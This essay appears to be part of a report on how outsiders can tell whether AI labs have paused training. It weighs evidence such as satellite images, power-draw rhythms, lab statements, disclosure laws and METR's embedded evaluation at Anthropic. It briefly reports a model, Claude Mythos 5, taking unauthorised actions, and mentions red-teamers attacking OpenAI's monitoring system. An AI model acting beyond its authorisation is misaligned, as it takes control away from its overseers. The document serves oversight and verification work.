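An analyst should start with an estimate from the base rate and adjust it as new evidence arrives, but most evidence about AI labs is ambiguous. If usage drops, a model is late and an employee talks about slowing down, a pause would explain all three, but so would the combination of a school holiday, a software fault and a cautious employee.

Intelligence analysts have the same problem. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, devised the best-known procedure for dealing with it and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He argues that most analysts pick the explanation they suspect is right, find that the evidence supports it and stop there, without noticing that the same evidence supports other explanations equally well.

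Under Heuer's procedure, the analyst lists every reasonable explanation across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. Working one row at a time, the analyst judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and deletes evidence that fits them all equally. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. The analyst then tries to rule explanations out, checks how far the conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence, and writes down in advance which future signs, called indicators, would change it.

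Heuer also warns against reading too much into a lack of evidence. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons soon, and India then tested them. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should not have expected to find signs of them. Heuer advises analysts to ask, before writing "there is no evidence," whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the explanation were true. Analysts usually can't expect to see evidence when a lab pauses quietly.

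### Does the method improve judgement?

US and UK government handbooks recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses, but it has done poorly in tests. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation either to use the technique, after half a day's training, or to work in their own way. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and what share of the population each tribe made up.

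Of the analysts trained in Heuer's method, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the tribes' population shares as base rates, while 13 of the 25 others did. Dhami and colleagues point out that the method gives no guidance on base rates.

With only 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of 20 percentage points, so it doesn't settle the question. Heuer tells analysts to judge an explanation by the evidence against it, but only 5 of the 25 trained analysts did. An earlier test with 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues review, found that the method reduced bias among novices but not among people with experience in analysis.

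Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative, in which the analyst starts with a base rate and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. The two approaches can be combined, since Heuer suggests that analysts can fill each cell of the matrix with the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. An analyst can therefore keep the list of rival explanations and the signs chosen in advance, but replace the count of contradictions with a calculation that includes the base rate.

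### Seven explanations and eight signs

Heuer thinks more than seven explanations may be unmanageable. For an apparent slowdown at an AI lab, seven cover most of the possibilities:

- Seasonal dip: customers use the lab's models less for a while, and training goes on as before.
- Chip migration: the lab moves its work to newer chips or to another data centre.
- Efficiency gain: the lab gets the same results with less compute.
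- Chips moved to inference: the lab gives chips to customers that it would otherwise have used for research.
- Declared pause: the lab stops some training and announces it.
- Undeclared pause: the lab stops some training and doesn't announce it.
- Declared pause with work continuing: the lab announces a stop, but some of the work that people believe has stopped goes on. The lab may be deceiving the public, or its announcement may be loosely worded.

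The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each sign is under each explanation, assuming a pause that lasts a few weeks.

| Sign | Seasonal dip | Chip migration | Efficiency gain | Chips moved to inference | Declared pause | Undeclared pause | Declared, work continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab announces a pause | Low | Low | Low | Low | Certain | None | Certain |
| Next model is late | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
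| Looser API limits or lower prices | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Smaller cloud commitments | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Slower research hiring | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Staff hint at a slowdown | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Power use at a training site changes its pattern | Low | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
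| Construction stalls in satellite images | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Heuer would delete the row on hiring, because hiring looks the same under every explanation. Cloud commitments and construction are useful only as signs of chip migration. An announcement separates declared pauses from the other explanations, but it cannot show whether the lab stopped the work. Of the eight signs, power use is the most likely to show that.

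An undeclared pause and a shift of chips to inference produce nearly the same signs. If a lab quietly stops a training run and uses the chips to serve customers, an outsider has little chance of learning whether the reason was safety or demand.

### What each sign shows and when it arrives

- Lab statements are the most informative sign, and usually the only one that identifies which work has stopped. For the three training pauses of 2026, the first statement came between about five days and five weeks after the pause began. The news of a restart can take longer.

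- A late release becomes visible months after the decisions that caused it, and it often has another cause. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards before release. That would have been enough to delay Astra without any pause in RL training. Some models have no release date to miss. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the July incident was for internal research only.

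- API limits and prices can change overnight, and customers notice at once. An API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, and labs cap how many requests each customer can make. Looser caps mean that the lab has more capacity for customers. The extra capacity could come from a paused run, a new data centre or a model that is cheaper to run.

- Cloud commitments appear in company accounts weeks after the quarter ends. Since the contracts run for years, only a cutback that a lab expected to last would be likely to change them.

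- Job adverts are public immediately, but a lab can move staff without advertising, as Anthropic did in April 2026, and the public may not learn of it for months.

- Staff remarks can arrive within days, and one of them gave the earliest hint of OpenAI's August slowdown. They are usually vague. A refusal to talk is weaker still. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the Hugging Face incident on 23 July, Fortune (2026) reported, but executives often do that during an investigation.

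- Satellite images and power data range from nearly immediate to months old, depending on the source.

### What satellites can see

Satellite images are good evidence of how large a data centre is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each one from its type and size and the number of fans. They then calculate the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

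IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

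These indicators measure capacity, not use. In satellite images, cooling towers look the same whether the chips are busy or idle, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that an analyst cannot determine the speed of the fans. It concludes that images are better for following construction than activity at a finished site.

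Images can help check company statements about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed that even the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Epoch AI also used images to establish that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had stopped in January 2025, a month before analysts reported the cancelled leases. But a halt in construction today affects the compute that a lab will have in a year or more, and is very weak evidence about the training it is doing now.

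Analysts often don't know which lab uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha data centre holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, but marks the identification of Google DeepMind as its user as "speculative". The problem is worse for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips under contracts that seldom name the buildings. Epoch AI's database of sites covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

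Heat is better evidence that a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a data centre has started operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, and the Federation of American Scientists' report suggests using such images to study data centres. They might show that a building has gone cold, but the building stays warm if a lab stops one run and gives the chips other work.

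Exhaust gases can show how hard a site's own power plant is working. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. They averaged its readings over two-week periods for the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. They first detected the plant's NOx emissions in December 2025, at 530 kilograms an hour, and the average after February 2026 was 870 kilograms an hour.

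Each two-week estimate has a random error of about 213 kilograms an hour, so the difference between two of them has an error of about 300. Emissions would have to change by about 600 kilograms an hour, or 70% of the average, to stand out clearly. The satellite could therefore detect a near-total shutdown but not a pause in a run that used a fifth of the site. Readers also couldn't tell whose work had stopped, since Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2. The method works there only because most of the turbines lack full emission controls. If the plant emitted only what its permit for permanent turbines allows, the satellite could not detect the emissions.

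### What power data can reveal

Training and inference use electricity differently, and the differences depend on how often someone takes a reading.

Training draws power more steadily than inference over hours and days. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, compare it to a large industrial plant, with thousands of chips running near full power for days or months. Inference power rises and falls with customers' daily and weekly use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that training peaked within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power, while inference peaked about 21% below it. On those figures, a site that moved entirely from training to inference would see its peak fall by nearly a fifth.

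A site that both trains models and serves customers is much harder to interpret, especially if the lab schedules training around peak customer demand, as Anthropic reportedly does. Flat usage could mean a site that only trains, or one that serves customers by day and trains at night.

Training has a more distinctive pattern of power use over seconds. About once a second, the chips in a large run stop calculating to exchange results, and power use falls during each exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm, which was tested on simulated data centres. A slow chip or a hot day changes the time each cycle takes, so the detector tracks the rhythm as it drifts.

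In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training runs, the detector caught at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second, and with only one it caught just 33%. The comparison sites mainly ran inference but also ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, so in principle the method could show that a lab had stopped its main run while smaller ones continued.

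There are several reasons to doubt that the detector would work as well on a real pause. All the test data came from a model, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. Other work with a regular cycle, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight, can set off the detector. Both of the pauses that labs disclosed in August 2026 were in RL training, which is partly inference, so its rhythm may be weaker or less regular than pretraining's. An outsider would also need a meter at the site, which requires either the operator's cooperation or legal powers.

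Grid companies have detailed readings but have found them hard to interpret. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of measurements by Dominion, the main electricity utility in Virginia, contained a regular swing of about 0.40 cycles a second, which people at first mistook for a stability problem on the grid. That is slower than the range Kimpson and colleagues assume for large training runs, but within their range for fine-tuning. They also found a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second in a single chip, caused by the chip's own power management, though this should mostly average out across thousands of chips. A clear rhythm in real data can therefore have more than one explanation.

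The rhythm may also become fainter, because rapid swings strain the grid and utilities want less of them. Southern Company, a US utility, now limits a facility's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, which includes the whole range of the training rhythm. Engineers are also designing equipment to smooth the swings. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for server racks that turns a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. With equipment like this, most of a one-second rhythm would disappear before reaching the grid, even if the lab wasn't trying to hide a training run.

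Sudden drops in a data centre's power demand are poor evidence of a pause. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that a site's demand can change by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second when a job starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault. Grid faults can cause larger drops. In July 2026 a transmission line fault in the Northern Virginia area cut off more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand, the largest event of its kind on record. Such drops happen when data centres switch to backup power to protect themselves. OpenAI was halting some of its work that same month, so an analyst could have wrongly linked the two events.

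Finding the right site is also hard because many other facilities draw steady power on this scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. It cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some of them using up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run continuously.

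### Updating from a 5% prior

Once an analyst has chosen the signs, a simple formula determines how far each one should move the estimate:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the lab has paused, divided by the probability of seeing it if the lab has not. The numbers below are illustrative and start from a 5% chance that a lab has paused (odds of 1 to 19). The 5% is within the 0.8% to 22% range derived from the record of disclosed pauses.

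| Sign | Chance if paused | Chance if not paused | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday dip in usage | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Lab announces a pause | 60% | 1% | 60 | 76% |
| Lab makes no announcement | 40% | 99% | 0.4 | 2% |

Out of 1,000 comparable cases, 50 would involve a pause, and the lab would announce 30 of those pauses. In about 10 of the other 950 cases, people would wrongly believe that the lab had announced a pause, perhaps because a headline had described a delay as one. A pause would therefore have occurred in about 30 of the 40 cases with an apparent announcement, or 76% using unrounded figures.

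A dip in usage would appear in 15 of the 50 cases with a pause and in about 238 of the 950 without one. Most dips would have ordinary causes, so seeing one barely changes the estimated chance of a pause.

The estimate after an announcement depends mostly on the 1% rate of false or misread announcements. If they were five times as common, the estimate would be 39% instead of 76%. If they were a tenth as common, it would be 97%. The 60% matters much less, since raising it to 90% only moves the estimate to 83%. An extra hour of analysis is therefore best spent reading the original statement to check that it describes a pause.

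The effect of silence depends on timing. The 40% applies only if the lab has had enough time to make an announcement. If a lab had only a 5% chance of announcing a pause within its first three days, silence on the third day would lower the estimate from 5% to about 4.8%. Silence after two months would lower it much more, but would not rule out a pause, because four in ten pauses in this example are never announced.

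### One statement, three stories

Fortune, Help Net Security (*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*) and other outlets covered OpenAI's statement of 18 August 2026 the same day. Gonzales (2026) covered it a day later in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*.

All three articles rest on the same statement, so the correct estimate is still 76%. An analyst who treated them as separate announcements would multiply the odds by 60 three times, raising them from 1 to 19 to more than 11,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.99%.

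The mistake is in the likelihood ratios assigned to the second and third articles. Once OpenAI has published a statement, a technology outlet is about equally likely to report it whether or not the statement is accurate. If that chance is 90% either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The extra articles only help rule out errors that one outlet might make alone, such as misquoting the statement.

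An article adds evidence when it has its own source. Axios's 7 August report was partly independent because it quoted a White House official confirming that OpenAI had given the government the same account. But the official knew only what OpenAI had told the administration, so the quotation should have a ratio well below 60.

Signs from different sources can also have the same cause. A school holiday could reduce ChatGPT traffic, searches for ChatGPT and requests from students, so the three drops together are little more evidence of a pause than any one of them.

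### OpenAI's August pause as it looked from outside

The table applies the same method to what the public could see before OpenAI's announcement on 18 August. It estimates the probability that OpenAI had paused RL training on its latest models at some point since 19 July, the earliest likely start. The estimate again starts at 5%, and the probabilities are rough judgements that take the earlier rows into account.

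| Date | What the public could see | Chance if paused | Chance if not paused | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a serious security incident during model testing | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| 23 July | Brockman avoids questions about it | 80% | 70% | 19% |
| 7 August | Axios reports a staff remark about "consciously slowing down research" | 20% | 5% | 49% |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra because of its hacking ability | 30% | 15% | 66% |
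| 17 August | OpenAI has still not announced a pause in RL training | 60% | 99% | 54% |

The day before the announcement, a careful outsider could have thought a pause about as likely as not, up from 5%. That estimate depends on the starting point. No lab had disclosed a pause before August, so 1% would have been easier to defend in July, and the same signs would then have raised it to only 18%. The probabilities are also probably too favourable, because it is easy to choose ones that fit when the outcome is known.

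The other signs would have provided almost no evidence. A two-week stop would hardly have affected OpenAI's cloud contracts or hiring, and the company said that work on customer products continued. The next accounts from Microsoft, one of its main suppliers, would cover the whole quarter to the end of September. Satellite images would have shown the same cooling equipment as before. No public source records how much power OpenAI's training uses, and chips freed by the pause may have gone to the smaller runs that continued.

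An outsider who correctly guessed that there was a pause could not have told that it covered RL training, that it lasted two weeks, or that OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run. The staff remark and the Astra restrictions would also fit a lab that kept training while its engineers were busy with security. The strongest signs may have come too late as well, since the pause ended between 2 and 18 August, possibly before Axios published.

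The most useful early sign was the incident itself, which isn't one of the eight signs in the earlier table. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 21 July and, in an update on 29 July, named several outside organisations helping with the review. All three training pauses of 2026 followed incidents of this kind, so an analyst choosing signs today should include such incidents. However, Meta's case and Anthropic's later delay show that the link is not reliable in either direction.

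The same method would have failed on Anthropic's pause in the same month. According to Nolan, this pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Treating that news like OpenAI's incident would have raised the estimated probability of a pause from 5% to 17%. On 14 August, while the pause was in force, Anthropic said that its safeguards would make a pause unnecessary. If a lab is three times as likely to say this when it has not paused, the statement would have lowered the estimate to about 7%.

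## Who can check a lab's account, and what the lab gains by it

Any estimate of whether training has stopped relies mostly on lab statements, yet Anthropic's statement of 14 August would have moved a careful analyst's estimate in the wrong direction. How far to trust such statements depends on who else can see what the lab is doing and on what the lab gains from its account.

### The case against taking Anthropic's word

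Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic is the only source for both its plan for a pretraining run and its decision to delay that run, and that it alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead. The essay makes the same complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Safety work is exempt, the company decides what counts as safety work, and nobody publishes a log of which jobs used the model.

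This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having invented anything. Large training runs get delayed when chips arrive late or the training data isn't ready. A lab that was going to start in January anyway could give a safety reason for the delay without changing its plans, and outsiders would see the same thing as if it had delayed for safety.

Outside readers can at least compare the company's statements with each other. In its S-1, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. On 30 November it gave the delay as at least six weeks and added a second reason, the quality of its alignment work. The two lengths are consistent, since a move from November to January could mean anything from 32 to 91 days. The second reason is new, and a sceptic could fairly ask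 why it wasn't in the S-1. Anthropic disclosed the delay before the original start date, so it wasn't making excuses for a start it had already missed, though it could have known in October that the run would be late.

### How far prospectus liability reaches

Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so believes Anthropic did move something. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over an untrue statement of material fact in the registration document, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, so the banks' lawyers have a reason to ask for evidence behind each claim.

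This protection covers only what the filing contains: a decision to delay, a minimum length for the delay and a reason. The November and January dates and the 14-day rule appeared in Amodei's essay, 11 days after the shares began trading. Investors could still sue over the essay under the general rules against securities fraud, but they would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A January start is also only a plan, so starting in March would not necessarily mean that Anthropic had lied.

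The law also deters a lab from hiding a delay much more than from exaggerating one. Investors recover money when the truth comes out and the shares fall. If Anthropic had secretly started the run in November as first planned, its shareholders would have owned part of a company that was further ahead than they had been told, and it is hard to see what they would have lost, apart from any damage to the company's reputation. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act without proof of investor losses, but it would first have to find out about the secret start.

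The delay appeared among the filing's risk factors, the list of risks to investors. A warning there protects a company from later lawsuits, so lawyers tend to include anything that might matter. The filing reportedly also includes a caution that Anthropic's call to "pace the frontier" does not describe its own timelines. Given that caution, investors could hardly complain if the company kept training at full speed after asking the industry to slow down, and an analyst shouldn't treat the call as evidence about Anthropic's schedule.

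The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic postponed a run by more than a month, but weak evidence of the reason. It doesn't describe how the chips were used in the meantime.

### What a lab gains by saying more or less

A lab that announces a stop may gain a reputation for caution out of proportion to what it has given up. Tech Trenches notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the listing, so none of Anthropic's products arrived late. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back for four months had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was a larger sacrifice than a six-week delay, but the delay got more press coverage. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement. MSCI was adding the company to its indexes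 that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

A company preparing to list its shares wants investors to think it is moving fast, but it also wants every setback on record before they buy. US law restricts promotional statements outside the prospectus during an offering, and companies usually stay careful about what they say for 25 days after trading starts. Anthropic filed confidentially at the start of June and began trading on 19 November, and in those months it still reported its security incidents and its August pause. Another lab's lawyers might be stricter, so silence from a lab that is about to list is even weaker evidence of a pause than usual.

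Competition gives a lab a reason to withhold details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An analyst needs those details to judge the size of a pause. Honest and dishonest labs both have this reason to be vague, so vagueness alone is poor evidence of deception.

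Government pressure can also push a lab toward or away from disclosing a pause. A lab that has just had an incident looks more responsible if it announces one. A lab that wants a law to bind its rivals benefits from showing that pauses are bearable, and Amodei is asking Congress for such a law. Tech Trenches contrasts his public position with a draft bill that, as Politico reported in October, Anthropic had been promoting in Washington. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, through which outsiders might learn of a pause. An Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise the language on state rules.

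A statement deserves more weight when it harms the lab that makes it. Anthropic's admission that it had flagged more than 10% of its RL environments for faults was embarrassing and brought the company no obvious benefit, so the admission is more credible than a claim that a delay was voluntary.

### What the law makes labs report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or of learning that the model will pass it. Developers reserve chips in advance, so the duty can arise before a run starts. Commission guidelines from July 2025 let developers either count operations or multiply chips by time, as outsiders do. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. Developers must also keep a record of the compute and the training time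 and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026.

If Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's delayed run is right, the run would use 150 times the EU threshold, and the Commission should hear of it early. But the Act does not require a developer to report a run's start date or any change to it. The public list of such models need not include their compute or dates.

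California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and RL. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. None of these disclosures has to include the dates of training runs. The law also bans materially false statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover a lab that announced a safety pause and kept training. Its protections for employees who report dangers would also help to expose such a lab. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for these companies. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is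 due to take effect in January 2027.

The US federal government came closest to a rule that would have recorded a delay. Under a 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations that were under way or planned to start within six months. If a company had listed a run for November in one report and for January in the next, the delay would have been visible to the government but not to the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

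Even full compliance with the remaining laws would tell outsiders little about a slowdown:

- Thresholds apply to the compute behind one model, so they miss most experiments, which took the larger part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.
- A lab can use a large unreleased model to teach a smaller one. The EU count includes the compute for generating the teaching data, but the Act doesn't clearly include the compute that trained the teacher.
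- A pause leaves a run's total unchanged.

The 10^26 threshold also misses more models as training becomes more efficient, including most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn with a lab's cooperation. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and RL, training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

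METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

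Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. This figure comes from informal polls, and METR called such evidence hard to interpret.

METR's visit overlapped with the August pause in higher-risk RL environments. The doubled pace is an average over a year, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down for a few weeks in August. The training dates in the assessment are more useful. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. It was still completing runs around the time of the pause, which fits its account that it had stopped only part of its RL. The dates are only to the nearest month, so they can't confirm that the pause lasted "several weeks",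 but METR's work shows that outsiders with enough access can date unreleased runs.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust both METR's honesty and its judgement on hard questions.

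Tadepalli credits AI with less of the speed-up than METR does, and research compute with more. They may partly be describing different periods, since METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Outsiders could judge this dispute better if they could see how Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown.

McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. The second reason is serious, but it applies far more to methods than to dates, because a rival learns almost nothing useful from knowing that a run stopped on 10 August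 and resumed on 2 September.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of the same subject. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

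The public sentence reported Anthropic's best estimate accurately but left out the uncertainty. A lab's description of a pause could also be accurate but incomplete. "We paused RL training in higher-risk environments" would be true whether those environments used 5% or 60% of the RL compute, and only someone who had seen the internal figures would know which.

Reviewers can also catch plainer mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

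### Evaluators who work inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

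McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the November assessment, which allowed much wider redaction, so the public has not yet seen how much METR can publish under the new terms.

Other evaluators have less access. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

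Commitments elsewhere are looser. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, and OpenAI has also promised to bring evaluators inside, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement commits companies to partner with outside evaluators or auditors, which could mean anything from hosting them in the office to having them briefly review one report. At OpenAI, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring system. The test was useful, but a short project on one system would not reveal whether a training run had stopped.

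Outside reviewers may not be fully independent of the labs. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and the labs still choose their own evaluators. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from labs, although the labs give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating after a dispute with Anthropic, but it would lose the access that makes its reports valuable.

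Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team with an employee's access will also receive more documents than it can read. This is a strong objection to treating METR's presence as a general guarantee of safety. It matters less for verifying a pause, because checking whether one large run is under way is a much smaller job than assessing all the risks at a company.

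### Could an embedded evaluator confirm a pause?

To confirm Anthropic's delay, an evaluator would need a copy of the plan from before the change, records of which jobs ran on which chips, and permission to publish the dates. The copy of the plan may already exist, because METR's staff were at Anthropic before November and the data for their assessment included forecasts for a future model. An outsider may therefore have seen the original date, contrary to what Tech Trenches assumes, though METR's November reports are about the pace of research and not the next run's schedule.

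The public terms don't settle whether METR's access, which is like that of the risk assessment teams, includes the job records. METR wouldn't need to see a model's architecture to tell whether it is training, but the ban on seeing the architecture would prevent METR from estimating the size of the run by counting operations.

CNA and UA.News do not list dates among the off-limits categories, though Anthropic might still treat them as sensitive training information. A short statement that pretraining of the next base model had not begun by a given day would reveal little to competitors. METR's staff will probably still be there in January and could make such a statement then. If they don't, it would be worth asking whether they lacked access, permission or time.

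The wording of the lab's claim matters as much as the evaluator's access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies' claims about risk are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence instead, so that other scientists can form their own views. A pause is easier to check than those claims because it comes down to jobs, chips and dates. Even so, an insider could not verify a pause in "higher-risk" environments without a list of them. The lab could make a checkable claim, such as "No pretraining job used more than 10,000 chips between 1 November and 15 January."

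A confirmation of this kind would be strong evidence. In the earlier example, an announcement raised the probability of a pause from 5% to 76%. Suppose an evaluator with access to the job records would confirm a real pause 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Its confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 18 and raise the probability to about 98%. If METR merely repeated Anthropic's account without looking at the records, its confirmation would add no more than another newspaper article.

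### Checking the chips instead of the company

Embedded evaluators can work only where a lab invites them. Researchers have proposed verification methods that would work between companies or countries that don't trust each other. Anthropic raised this problem in June, writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

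The best-known proposal is Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Under this proposal, each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the fingerprints they found.

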